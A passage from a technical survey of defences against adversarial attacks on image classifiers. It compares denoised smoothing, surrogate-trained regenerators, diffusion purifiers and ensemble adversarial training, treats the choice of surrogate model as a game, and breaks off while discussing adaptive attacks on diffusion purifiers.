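This regenerator's task is easier than that of the earlier ones because it removes noise that the defender added from a known distribution. Training it therefore requires no perturbed images and no attack-source model.

Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. The label stays the same for every perturbation whose Euclidean length is below

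radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve that has a share p of the distribution below it. Suppose that σ is 0.25, and that 90% of the noisy copies get one label and 10% another. Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

An attacker who moves the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The old and new clouds overlap, so a label given to 90% of the old cloud must still apply to a good part of the new one. In the worst case its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − d/σ), which is 68% for a shift of 0.2 and 50% for a shift of 0.32, where the other label has an equal share.

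This argument does not depend on how F or R works, or on which surrogate helped to train R. If R suits the victim poorly, the copies' labels disagree more often, which lowers p_A and shrinks the radius. Even an attacker who knows every weight of both networks cannot change the majority label within that radius.

The defender cannot compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so they use a lower bound estimated from a sample. Salman and colleagues normally used 10,000 noisy copies per image and an error rate of 0.001, so each certified radius has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being too large. The sample size also limits the radius. If all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is 0.9993, which gives a radius of 0.80 at σ = 0.25. With only 100 copies, all given the same label, the bound is 0.933 and the radius is 0.375.

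These radii are small compared with the budgets in earlier sections. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them, so an attack that shifts every value by 8/255 has a length of 1.74. A radius of 0.5 covers a uniform shift of only about 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.33/255 on an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The certificate covers the label's stability, not its correctness, so certified accuracy at a given radius counts the test images that the pipeline labels correctly and certifies beyond that radius.

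### Where the surrogates come in

Salman and colleagues compared two losses. The first is a pixel loss, the mean squared error (MSE):

L_MSE = ‖R(x + n) − x‖₂²

The second, the stability loss, penalises the regenerator when a classifier S stops giving the image its original label:

L_stab = J(S(R(x + n)), label that S gives to x)

S is the victim itself if the victim is open, or one or more surrogates if it is closed. The stability loss resembles the class-label loss of Liao and colleagues, except that the target is the classifier's own label, so unlabelled images are enough. Replacing that target with the correct label made little difference. A third option was to train with the MSE loss, then fine-tune with the stability loss.

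For surrogates, Salman and colleagues used ordinary classifiers trained on the same dataset as the victim, whereas DBMA's surrogate is a stolen copy of the victim. They sent the victim no queries during training, but their method assumes that the defender has the victim's training images or can find public models trained on them.

The table gives certified accuracy in percent at four radii. The victim was a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

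| Dataset | Regenerator trained with | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No regenerator | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Surrogates (closed victim) | 45 | 20 | 15 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | The victim itself (open) | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 |
| ImageNet | No regenerator | 32 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Surrogates (closed victim) | 48 | 31 | 19 | 12 |
| ImageNet | The victim itself (open) | 50 | 33 | 20 | 14 |

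The share of protection retained, calculated as in the previous section, is 78% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25 but 45% at 0.5. On ImageNet it is 89% and 93%, respectively. The ImageNet result is weak evidence of transfer to unfamiliar architectures, though, because the surrogates for the ResNet-50 were a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34, trained on the same photographs.

Similarity between the networks may be only part of the explanation. The 14 CIFAR-10 surrogates also included several networks related to the victim, including a ResNet-18 and two Wide-ResNets, as well as less similar designs such as VGG, DenseNet and MobileNet. Training also differed between the datasets. On ImageNet, every stability-trained regenerator started from an MSE-trained one, while on CIFAR-10 the best results for the closed classifier at σ = 0.25 came from stability training from scratch.

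Each figure in the table is also the best over several noise levels and settings, so two figures in one column may come from different values of σ. At radius 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the closed pipeline had a clean accuracy of 81% and the open one 72%, probably because the closed one used less noise. At 0.75 and above, the closed pipeline's clean accuracy was 21% or less. Its certified accuracy of 13% at radius 1.0 is hardly useful, since a classifier that always predicted the same class would have a certified accuracy of 10% at any radius.

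### One surrogate or fourteen

When Salman and colleagues trained the regenerator from scratch with the stability loss, it needed all 14 surrogates to work well with the unseen ResNet-110, especially at high noise levels. When they instead started from an MSE-trained regenerator, a single surrogate, a Wide-ResNet-28-10, did about as well as 14. They relied on this finding when they used one surrogate at a time on ImageNet, where training takes more compute.

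A likely reason is that the stability loss, like Liao's logit loss, allows the regenerator to fit the quirks of the surrogate that guides it, and training from scratch does this over 600 passes through the data. With fourteen surrogates, there are fewer shared quirks to fit. Fine-tuning lasts only 20 passes at a low learning rate and starts from a network that already reconstructs images, so the regenerator is less likely to drift towards one surrogate's quirks. Some drift remains. The fine-tuned regenerator left strange artefacts in a picture of an elephant, which the MSE-trained one did not, but it still gave better certificates.

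The second recipe is attractive for a defender with a limited budget. With the smallest network on CIFAR-10, it took 1.1 hours on one graphics card (0.78 for MSE training and 0.32 for fine-tuning), compared with 9.8 hours for stability training from scratch. The defender must train a separate regenerator for each noise level.

### Four commercial services

The most realistic test used the image-labelling services of Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose models are secret. Salman and colleagues took the highest-scoring label from each service as its answer. They certified 100 random ImageNet pictures using 100 noisy copies of each, which required 10,000 queries for every combination of service and regenerator. The regenerators were trained with MSE, and some were then fine-tuned on one of three ResNets.

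Both kinds of regenerator gave higher certified accuracy than smoothing the service directly, and the fine-tuned ones generally did best. This is encouraging for transfer between classifiers, since no service had any known relation to the surrogates. But the main comparison uses only the best of the three fine-tuned regenerators for each service, chosen by their results on the test pictures. Taken separately, the fine-tuned regenerators roughly matched or beat the MSE-trained one, which is a more modest result. Salman and colleagues published these results as curves over 100 pictures, which cannot reveal a difference of a few points.

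The small number of copies also limited the certified radii. At σ = 0.25, no picture could have a radius above 0.375, assuming the usual error rate. Certified accuracy rose when the group repeated the Azure test with 1,000 copies. The defender has to pay for a query on each copy whenever a picture needs a certificate. A simple vote without a certificate can use far fewer copies, perhaps ten.

### Estimating the victim's gradient from queries

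A defender who doubts the surrogates can try to recover the victim's own gradient. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, did this by changing one input value slightly and querying the victim again. If z is the image that the victim receives and ℓ the stability loss, then

∂ℓ/∂zᵢ ≈ (ℓ(z + μeᵢ) − ℓ(z)) / μ,

where μ is a small step and eᵢ changes only value i. Doing this for every value of a CIFAR-10 image takes more than 3,000 queries. Changing many values at once in random directions takes fewer, but the estimate becomes noisy. With 192 random directions per image, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 5.06%, compared with 30.22% for the same method with true gradients.

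The group solved this by making the victim's input smaller. They trained an autoencoder that compresses each image into 192 numbers and expands it again. They then froze the expanding half and treated it as the first part of the victim, which gave the victim 192 inputs. The compressing half became the end of the regenerator. A complete gradient estimate then took 193 queries, one for each number and one for the starting point.

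With this design, certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-110 was 54.87% at radius 0.25 and 35.50% at radius 0.5. With true gradients instead of queries, the same design reached 59.12% and 38.50%, only three or four points higher.

The surrogate-trained regenerator of Salman and colleagues reached 45% and 20% on the same architecture. Zhang and colleagues did not train one themselves, so the comparison is between two papers with different settings. Their set-up does not seem to have been easier, because their version of Salman's open-victim method scored 51.74% and 30.22%, below the original 56% and 41%. Some of the advantage may come from the autoencoder rather than the victim's gradient. The autoencoder added seven or eight points even with true gradients, and it might also help a surrogate-trained regenerator.

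Training took almost 6 billion queries, from 600 passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with 192 queries per image in each pass. A pass took 29 minutes instead of one, so the full training took about 12 days. Pre-training with the MSE loss, which saved much effort with surrogates, did not help here and lowered the result at radius 0.25 to 42.61%. The method also needs the victim's probabilities, since a tiny change to the input almost never changes the label.

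With larger images, compression becomes the main problem, reducing accuracy more than gradient estimation does. In a test on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the autoencoder compressed each image to 1,152 numbers. Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 81.67% with true gradients and no autoencoder, 63.40% with true gradients and the autoencoder, and 52.80% with estimated gradients and the autoencoder.

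### A pretrained diffusion model instead of surrogates

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, found a way to avoid both surrogates and training queries. Smoothing needs a network that removes Gaussian noise, and diffusion models learn to do exactly that. DiffPure uses them too, but without a certificate. The defender only has to find the diffusion model's noise level t that matches σ,

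(1 − ᾱₜ) / ᾱₜ = σ²,

multiply each noisy copy by √ᾱₜ, and take the model's single best estimate of the clean image. One diffusion model serves every value of σ.

On ImageNet this gave a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5, against 31% for Salman's closed classifier. Part of the gap arises because Carlini and colleagues used a large transformer as the classifier, with a clean accuracy of 88.6% before smoothing. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) allow a fairer comparison in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, where they put a pretrained diffusion model in front of an unmodified ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the architecture used in the two earlier studies.

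| Defence for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-110 | Source | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerator trained on surrogates | Salman and colleagues | 45 | 20 | 15 |
| Regenerator trained with estimated gradients | Zhang and colleagues | 54.9 | 35.5 | 16.4 |
| Regenerator trained on the open victim | Salman and colleagues | 56 | 41 | 28 |
| Pretrained diffusion model | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 61.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 |
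| No regenerator, classifier trained on noisy images | Cohen's method, as given by Salman and colleagues | 59 | 45 | 31 |

The diffusion model did best among the defences that leave the victim classifier unchanged, and about as well as training the classifier on noisy images. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested 500 images, so a two-point difference could be chance, but the diffusion model's lead over the surrogate-trained regenerator is far larger.

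Surprisingly, a network with no guide model beats one trained on the victim itself. The range of noise used in training may partly explain this. Carlini and colleagues trained several versions of a diffusion model and measured how well a transformer classified the denoised images at σ = 0.5. Accuracy was 60.1% after training on only that noise level, 68.1% after training on three levels, and 72.3% after training on the full range. Salman's regenerators were each trained on a single level, so some of the benefit of the stability loss may have come from compensating for weak denoising.

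Taking one estimate also worked better than running the diffusion model's usual chain of steps. Each step adds new noise, which destroys information about the picture, and at high noise levels the model starts adding details that belong to another class. A sampler that adds no noise along the way did better still. At σ = 0.5 it raised a Wide-ResNet's accuracy on the rebuilt images from 64.0% to 73.0%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy. This adds a lot of computation, because a certificate takes thousands of copies, but it requires no extra queries to the victim.

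The diffusion model in the CIFAR-10 experiments was trained on CIFAR-10 itself. For more specialised images, a defender might find it easier to get a few surrogate classifiers than a suitable diffusion model.

### The remaining mismatch with the victim

A single estimate is never perfect, and Hedayatnia and colleagues show where the error comes from. If n_θ is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise, now scaled to a standard deviation of 1, then the rebuilt image is

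x̂ = x + σ · (n − n_θ).

Any error in the noise estimate carries over to the rebuilt image, multiplied by σ. Across 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between clean and rebuilt versions grew steadily with the noise level. The victim classifier therefore receives images unlike those it was trained on, a problem known as covariate shift.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the classifier on especially harmful reconstructions. They search for noise that produces these, using gradient steps much like those of an attack. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 45.2% with the untouched classifier, 57.0% after fine-tuning on ordinary reconstructions, and 62.8% with their method. At radius 1.0, it was 23.0%, 42.8% and 46.6%, respectively. The order was the same on ImageNet at radius 0.5, with 62%, 68% and 74%, although on only 100 pictures.

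None of these gains is available for a closed victim, so their size shows how much is still lost without access. The loss also depends on the victim. Carlini and colleagues found that a transformer pretrained on a larger dataset had higher certified accuracy on rebuilt images than a Wide-ResNet, at 63.0% against 55.7% for radius 0.5. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 65.5% and 63.8%, so the mismatch had reduced the Wide-ResNet's accuracy much more.

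Later work has mostly built on this design. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combined diffusion models with classifiers already trained for smoothing. This raised the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%, but it again requires control over the classifier. *Beyond Classification* (2025) extends the evaluation to other tasks. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) questions the use of one noise level for all images, but still builds its base classifiers with a diffusion model.

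If the classifier is closed, the remaining option is to adapt the diffusion model instead. Hedayatnia and colleagues suggest that the stability loss would suit this better than the usual diffusion loss, but they consider such training expensive and not always practical. It would also need a classifier's gradient, so the defender would have to use a surrogate again or pay for the queries.

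## Choosing a surrogate when the attacker's model is unknown

The certificate in denoised smoothing holds whichever surrogate the defender uses, but an ordinary regenerator has no such guarantee. The defender has to choose a surrogate without knowing which model the attacker will use. The attacker usually chooses later, when the defended pipeline is already in service.

Nayak and colleagues measured how much each side's choice of surrogate matters by repeating their CIFAR-10 experiment, in which DBMA defends an AlexNet and the attacker steals the finished pipeline. For each side's stolen copy, they used a ResNet-18, an AlexNet or a half-size AlexNet. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

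| Defender's surrogate | Clean | Half-size AlexNet attacker | AlexNet attacker | ResNet-18 attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73.77 | 50.63 | 40.56 | 29.48 |
| AlexNet | 74.67 | 48.50 | 36.93 | 28.44 |
| Half-size AlexNet | 74.94 | 47.83 | 35.37 | 26.79 |

DBMA's headline figure of 50.63% is the highest of the nine. An attacker who switches from the half-size AlexNet to ResNet-18 lowers accuracy by 20 to 21 points, whichever surrogate the defender used. The defender's best surrogate is only 3 to 5 points better than the worst. Most of the uncertainty about the pipeline's protection therefore comes from the attacker's choice of model.

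Although the victim was an AlexNet, ResNet-18 was a better surrogate than AlexNet for both sides. With ResNet-18, the defender did 1 to 4 points better and the attacker lowered accuracy by a further 8 to 11 points. The attacker's result is less surprising given that the attacker has to imitate the whole pipeline, and a U-Net followed by an AlexNet is much deeper than an AlexNet alone.

### Reading the table as a game

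In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses. Write A(i, j) for the accuracy when the defender trains with surrogate i and the attacker uses surrogate j. The defender wants A to be high and the attacker wants it low. If the defender commits first and the attacker then makes the best reply, the defender can guarantee

guaranteed level = max over i of (min over j of A(i, j)).

The lowest figures in the three rows are 29.48, 28.44 and 26.79, so the defender can guarantee at least 29.48% by choosing ResNet-18. If the attacker had to commit first, the defender would choose the highest figure in the attacker's column. Those figures are 50.63, 40.56 and 29.48, so the attacker would also choose ResNet-18, and the result would again be 29.48%. Game theorists call such a cell a saddle point. Neither side could do better by learning the other's choice in advance, so the defender doesn't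 need to guess the attacker's model.

The guarantee covers only the options in the table. AutoAttack is the weakest of the three attacks in every pairing, and projected gradient descent lowers the ResNet-18 pairing to 21.93%. This pairing is still a saddle point if the attacker can choose the attack as well as the surrogate. The defender's three surrogates also rank in the same order against every attacker under all three attacks.

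Clean accuracy ranks them in the opposite order. If a share q of incoming images carries perturbations, then

overall accuracy = (1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · robust accuracy.

Against a ResNet-18 attacker using AutoAttack, training the regenerator on a ResNet-18 surrogate instead of the half-size AlexNet raises accuracy by 2.69 points on perturbed images and lowers it by 1.17 points on clean ones. ResNet-18 therefore gives more correct answers overall only if q, the share of images that are perturbed, is above 1.17 / (1.17 + 2.69), or about 30%. Few services face that many attacks. Choosing ResNet-18 still makes sense if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake, which is presumably why the defender wants a regenerator.

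### Whether capacity explains the pattern

Nayak and colleagues attribute these results to network capacity. They observed that larger surrogates were more accurate, and argue that more accurate surrogates give better gradients, which help both attackers and defenders. They advise the defender to use a surrogate with higher capacity than the attacker's.

The table gives little support to the idea that relative capacity matters. When the attacker and defender use the same network, accuracy is 47.83% for the half-size AlexNet, 36.93% for AlexNet and 29.48% for ResNet-18. If the outcome depended on the difference in capacity, these figures should be similar. A larger surrogate for the defender raises accuracy by a few points against every attacker, including one that uses the same network, and a larger surrogate for the attacker lowers it by many more points for every defender.

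The rest of the explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. All three networks are convolutional, and two are versions of the same design, so the comparison includes only one change of architecture. Nayak and colleagues treat ResNet-18 as the largest network, but it also has shortcut connections that AlexNet lacks. ResNet-18 may not be the largest, either. The original AlexNet has about 60 million weights, roughly five times as many as the original ResNet-18, although versions adapted to CIFAR-10 can be much smaller.

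Capacity and imitation accuracy also rise together in this experiment. A tester could separate them by training several ResNet-18 surrogates on different numbers of stolen answers, which would vary imitation accuracy but not network size. If protection rose with imitation accuracy, a defender should pick the surrogate that agrees best with the victim.

The table has no error bars, but another of the group's experiments gives a rough idea of the noise. When they replaced DBMA's wavelets with two other families, accuracy varied by 1.3 points under AutoAttack and 2.5 points under projected gradient descent, and no family was clearly best. ResNet-18's lead over AlexNet in the hardest column is only 1.04 points, so it could be chance. Its 5.19-point lead over the half-size AlexNet in the middle column is less likely to be chance. The consistent ranking also favours ResNet-18, but it is weaker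 evidence than nine independent comparisons would be, because all nine use the same three regenerators.

We also don't know how much of the 29.48% is due to the defence, because Nayak and colleagues do not report the undefended AlexNet's accuracy against the ResNet-18 attacker. Its accuracy is 11.65% against the half-size AlexNet attacker and 8.55% against the AlexNet attacker. If it is between zero and 8.55% against the ResNet-18 attacker, DBMA adds 21 to 29 points, compared with 39 and 32 points against the two weaker attackers.

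### Changing how each side steals

In those tests, the attacker and the defender both used Black-Box Ripper. Nayak and colleagues also tried Sanyal and colleagues' label-only method for either side. These are the AutoAttack results when the defender's surrogate is a ResNet-18 and the attacker's is a half-size AlexNet.

| Defender's stealing method | Clean | Attacker uses Black-Box Ripper | Attacker uses label-only method |
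|---|---|---|---|
| Black-Box Ripper | 73.77 | 50.63 | 43.05 |
| Label-only method | 72.45 | 51.00 | 40.60 |

The attacker's choice of method again affects accuracy more than the defender's. When the attacker switches to the label-only method, accuracy falls by 7.6 or 10.4 points, depending on the defender's method. When the defender switches, accuracy changes by 0.4 or 2.5 points, depending on the attack. Accuracy was slightly lower when the defender used the same method as the attacker, so neither method is the defender's best choice against both attacks. But the label-only attack is stronger whichever method the defender uses, so the defender can plan for it and choose Black-Box Ripper, which keeps accuracy at 43.05% or higher against either attack.

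Withholding the probabilities would therefore not stop the stronger attacker here.

The group also tested data-free model extraction, a method by Jean-Baptiste Truong and colleagues that uses no proxy images. With a full AlexNet as the attacker's surrogate, the defended pipeline scored 55.04% against this method, 40.56% against Black-Box Ripper and 32.57% against the label-only method. Changing the stealing method can shift the score by 22 points, about as much as changing the architecture.

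The two effects seem to add up. Switching from Black-Box Ripper to the label-only method lowered the defender's accuracy by 7.6 points when the attacker used the half-size AlexNet and by 8.0 when the attacker used AlexNet. If the switch also lowered accuracy by 8 points when the attacker used ResNet-18, accuracy would fall from 29.48% to about 21% under AutoAttack, and would be about 15% under projected gradient descent. Nayak and colleagues did not test this combination, so 29.48% is not an established lower limit for DBMA's accuracy.

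### A larger victim

Nayak and colleagues also defended a ResNet-34, which had a clean accuracy of 95.66% without DBMA. They report two pairings.

| Defender's surrogate | Attacker's surrogate | Clean with DBMA | AutoAttack, undefended | AutoAttack with DBMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-18 | 87.06 | 11.82 | 25.11 |
| ResNet-18 | AlexNet | 88.40 | 27.85 | 56.65 |

DBMA adds 13 points in the first pairing and 29 in the second. Because both surrogates change at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the defender's better surrogate. With no defence, the two attackers differ by 16 points, which is about half of the 31.5-point difference between the defended pipelines, and the other half could come from either surrogate.

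Clean accuracy doesn't depend on the attacker, so it allows a direct comparison of the defender's surrogates. The ResNet-18 surrogate scored 1.3 points higher than AlexNet here but 0.9 points lower with the AlexNet victim. Perhaps a surrogate similar to the victim helps the regenerator preserve clean images, but two differences of about a point are weak evidence. Testing the other two pairings, ResNet-18 against ResNet-18 and AlexNet against AlexNet, would show whether the saddle point found with the AlexNet victim also appears here.

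### When no single surrogate is best

Some tables have no saddle point. Suppose the defender can train a regenerator with either a convolutional or a transformer surrogate, and the attacker has the same two options. The accuracies below are invented.

| Defender's surrogate | Convolutional attacker | Transformer attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 60 | 30 |
| Transformer | 40 | 50 |

Each regenerator does best against the kind of attacker it was trained with. The convolutional surrogate guarantees 30% and the transformer 40%. Now suppose the defender keeps both regenerators and picks one at random for each image, using the convolutional one with probability p. The expected accuracy is

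- against the convolutional attacker: 60p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 20p
- against the transformer attacker: 30p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 20p

These are equal, at 45%, when p = 1/4. The random choice, which game theorists call a mixed strategy, guarantees five percentage points more on average than the better single regenerator.

MagNet similarly chose at random among several autoencoders. Random choice works less well if the attacker can resubmit a failed image, because each attempt may go through a different regenerator. An attacker who steals the randomised pipeline can also use outputs from both regenerators to train a surrogate that imitates the mixture. The table has no column for that attacker, so the 45% figure no longer applies.

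The defender could instead train one regenerator on perturbations from both surrogates, which would add a row to the table. If this regenerator scored 52% and 48%, its guaranteed level of 48% would beat the mixture. If training on both made it worse at each task, and it scored 44% and 42%, the mixture would be better. The defender would have to test which of these happens. The closest evidence comes from researchers who retrained classifiers on perturbations from several models.

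### Ensemble adversarial training

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) describes a fault in a fast form of adversarial training, which attacks the classifier with a single gradient step at each update and trains it on the resulting images. The classifier can lower its training loss by becoming robust, but also by becoming so sharply curved around each image that a single gradient step no longer finds a harmful perturbation. An Inception-v3 trained this way misclassified 26.6% of images when the one-step attack used its own gradients, but 36.3% when the attack used those of an ordinary Inception-v4.

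They solved this by taking some of the perturbed training images from other classifiers with fixed weights. The classifier in training cannot make those attacks weaker, so it has to learn to resist them. For each batch, the program randomly selects the source of the attacks from among the classifier in training and the fixed classifiers.

The group tested the result with Inception-v4, a 50-layer ResNet and a 101-layer ResNet, none of which had supplied training images. They ran five attacks on each network and on all three together, with a budget of 16/256. The table shows accuracies for Inception-v3 on ImageNet, converted from the group's error rates.

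| Source of perturbed training images | Clean | Worst of 20 transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 48.8 |
| The classifier itself | 78.0 | 59.2 |
| Itself and two fixed classifiers | 76.4 | 66.0 |
| Itself and three fixed classifiers | 75.8 | 66.6 |

The first two fixed classifiers raised the worst-case accuracy by 6.8 points. The third added only 0.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by the same amount. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit came from separating the attack from the classifier in training, and that a greater variety of sources helped only a little. Extra sources also gave little or no benefit in their tests on handwritten digits. With three fixed sources instead of one, the worst-case error fell from 6.6% to 6.5% for one small network and rose from 6.8% to 8.8% for another.

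DBMA's regenerator already trains on images made with a fixed surrogate, so adding more surrogates would bring only variety, which was the less useful part in these experiments. But the held-out networks were all convolutional and closely related to the training sources, so variety might matter more against an unfamiliar kind of attacker.

The paper also proves a bound on the error under a future attacker. Leaving out terms that shrink as the training set grows, it is

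error under future attack ≤ error under training attacks + discrepancy.

The discrepancy compares how often two classifiers agree on images from a training attack with how often they agree on images from the future attack. For each training attack, it uses the pair of classifiers whose agreement changes most, and these changes are then averaged over the training attacks. The discrepancy is small if the future attack separates robust classifiers from weak ones in much the same way as the training attacks. A defender would need images from the future attacker to estimate it, so they cannot use the bound to check in advance whether they have chosen the right surrogates.

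Tramèr and colleagues also give an example of why the defender should look at worst-case accuracy. In the 2017 competition that Liao and colleagues won, the winning regenerator averaged 95.3% accuracy but scored only 11.8% on some attacks. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy changed images at random before passing them to an ensemble-trained classifier, and it never fell below 53.6%.

### Defending against attacks from public models

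*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) treats the choice of source models as a game. The attacker can download any public classifier for the task and compute perturbations on it, but cannot train a network or send many queries to the target. The attacker therefore chooses from a finite list of pairs, each consisting of a public model and an attack method.

They first trained four classifiers, each on perturbations from a different public model, and tested every classifier against every source. When the defender chose a classifier at random and the attacker chose a source at random, each with the best probabilities, average accuracy was 73.0%. A single classifier trained on all four sources scored between 90.4% and 96.3% against the same attacks, at least 17 points higher.

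Sitawarin and colleagues chose their source models by first grouping public models by how they had been trained. Training method affected the defence more than the other kinds of diversity they considered, including architecture. For CIFAR-10 they used four groups: ordinary training, adversarial training with a limit per pixel, adversarial training with a limit on Euclidean length, and training to resist corruptions such as blur. They initially picked one model from each group, taking the most robust one in every group except ordinary training. They then checked attacks from all the public models and replaced a chosen model if another in its group produced a stronger attack.

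They tested the finished classifiers against 264 transfer attacks, from 24 public models and 11 attack methods. On CIFAR-10, the results were as follows.

| Source models used in training | Clean | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| One from each group, chosen by the rule | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| One from each group, chosen at random | 95.0 | 77.3 |
| Four chosen at random | 95.2 | 62.9 |
| No ordinary model | 95.4 | 83.4 |
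| No model trained with a per-pixel limit | 95.3 | 80.6 |
| No model trained with a Euclidean limit | 95.0 | 60.1 |
| No corruption-resistant model | 94.9 | 56.9 |

Omitting one group could lower accuracy against attacks by more than 30 points, but increasing the number of sources from 4 to 8, 12 or 24 raised it by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about as much. Training on some groups also protected against attacks from others. Training on a single Euclidean-limit model gave over 80% accuracy against attacks from the per-pixel group, but training on a per-pixel model gave little protection against attacks from the Euclidean-limit group.

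Attacks from unfamiliar sources or methods did only slightly more damage on CIFAR-10, lowering the worst-case accuracy from 90.3% to 88.6%. The drop was larger on ImageNet, from 70.6% to 63.0%, though an adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture scored only 36.2%. Combining several public models did not make the attack stronger, and Tramèr and colleagues found the same with their three held-out networks. Both groups tried only simple combinations.

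These results suggest that DBMA's table is missing columns for some important attackers. The attackers it includes used different architectures, but all trained their surrogates by ordinary imitation. An attacker could also train the surrogate on perturbed images, and *Defense That Attacks* found that this makes perturbations transfer better.

### What applies to a regenerator

Sitawarin and colleagues warn that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate and might get past their defence. DBMA assumes this kind of attacker, so we can't use the 88.6% to predict how well a similar regenerator would do. Sitawarin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier is also weak against an attacker who searches for a perturbation by querying it, and 1,000 queries per image lowered its accuracy to 8.8%. Adding random noise raised this to 79.8%, but lowered clean accuracy by about 7 points.

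Both groups also retrain the classifier, which can move its decision boundaries. A regenerator has to work with the victim's existing boundaries, so a defender with a closed victim can also use several sources but shouldn't expect the same gains.

These methods use the other models only as attack-source models and have no guide model in the training loss, so their results don't show which network should guide a regenerator. In DBMA, the defender's surrogate is both the guide and the attack-source model, and the table doesn't show which role made ResNet-18 the better choice. The group could find out by training two more regenerators, one with ResNet-18 as the guide and AlexNet as the attack-source model, and one with the roles reversed. For guides, the closest evidence is from denoised smoothing, where 14 surrogates helped when training started from scratch, but one was enough after training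 with a pixel loss.

Using several attack-source models takes little extra computation, because the defender can compute the perturbed images once and store them. Using several guides takes more, because they slow down every update. If no public models exist for the task, the defender has to create each surrogate by model stealing. This needn't multiply the queries to the victim, because the defender can save Black-Box Ripper's images with the victim's outputs and train any number of surrogates on them.

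### A procedure for choosing

The steps below are a suggestion based on these results, and nobody has tested them as a whole.

1. Steal the victim once, save the images and answers, and train several surrogates on them. Include different architectures, at least one network larger than the victim seems to require, and one trained on perturbed images.
2. Compare each surrogate's labels with the victim's on proxy images kept out of training, and discard the poor imitators.
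3. Train a regenerator with the surrogate that agrees best. Then simulate several attackers who steal the finished pipeline, varying their architectures and stealing methods, and run projected gradient descent as well as AutoAttack. Run the same attackers against the undefended victim to get a baseline. If correct labels are unavailable, use the victim's label for each clean image.
4. Train regenerators with the other surrogates and test each against the strongest attacker from step 3. That attacker has to steal each new pipeline afresh, so testing only the strongest one saves many queries.
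5. Test the best regenerator against the remaining attackers. If the same attacker is still the strongest, the defender has found a saddle point and can stop comparing surrogates. In DBMA's table, this takes five of the nine pairings for a defender who starts with ResNet-18 and seven for one who starts with AlexNet.
6. If a different attacker is now the strongest, train one regenerator on perturbations from all the surrogates that did well against some attacker. Compare its lowest accuracy with the guaranteed level of the best single regenerator, and with that of a random mixture if the service can prevent repeated attempts.
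7. Retrain the two best candidates from new random starting weights to see whether their order changes. Then test the winner against an attacker that played no part in the earlier steps, and report the lowest accuracy together with the attacker that caused it.

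## Testing against an attacker who takes the regenerator into account

The attackers in DBMA's tests all work through a stolen copy of the defended pipeline, which only approximates the original. An attacker who has the weights of both networks can compute gradients through the original itself. Defences that keep accuracy high against attacks that ignore the defence often fail against this stronger attacker. Early learned defences, including MagNet and the regenerator of Liao and colleagues, generally failed.

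### Why the protection disappears

By the chain rule, the gradient that an attacker needs for the whole pipeline is

∇ₓ J(F(R(x)), y) = D_R(x)ᵀ · ∇_z J(F(z), y), where z = R(x).

The matrix D_R(x) describes how each pixel of the rebuilt image changes with each pixel of the input. An oblivious attack leaves this factor out, so it cannot account for which perturbations the regenerator will remove.

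Suppose an attacker's budget allows only one of two patterns. The first raises the victim's loss by 10 and the second by 4 (the numbers are invented), and an increase of 3 is enough to change the label. The regenerator shrinks the first pattern to a tenth and leaves the second alone. An oblivious attacker chooses the first pattern, which now raises the loss by only 1, so the regenerator scores 100% on that test. An attacker who includes D_R chooses the second, which still raises the loss by 4, and the regenerator scores zero.

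The regenerator can also add weaknesses, because it is a neural network too. In a diffusion purifier, an attacker can use gradients through the whole pipeline to manipulate the noise-estimating network, so that the denoising steps themselves lead to an image that the classifier gets wrong (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024, *DiffBreak*). Many researchers expected diffusion purifiers to avoid this problem, since a diffusion model should only produce natural images. *DiffBreak* argues that this expectation assumes the noise-estimating network behaves correctly on an attacked image.

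### The 2023 re-evaluation of diffusion purifiers

Computing those gradients for a diffusion purifier takes a lot of memory. The purifier runs its network many times per image, and ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every run. Testers therefore relied on two shortcuts. The adjoint method solves a second equation backwards instead of storing the steps, and its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) runs the real purifier forwards but computes the gradient from a simpler function. That function is usually the identity, which assumes the purifier returns its input unchanged.

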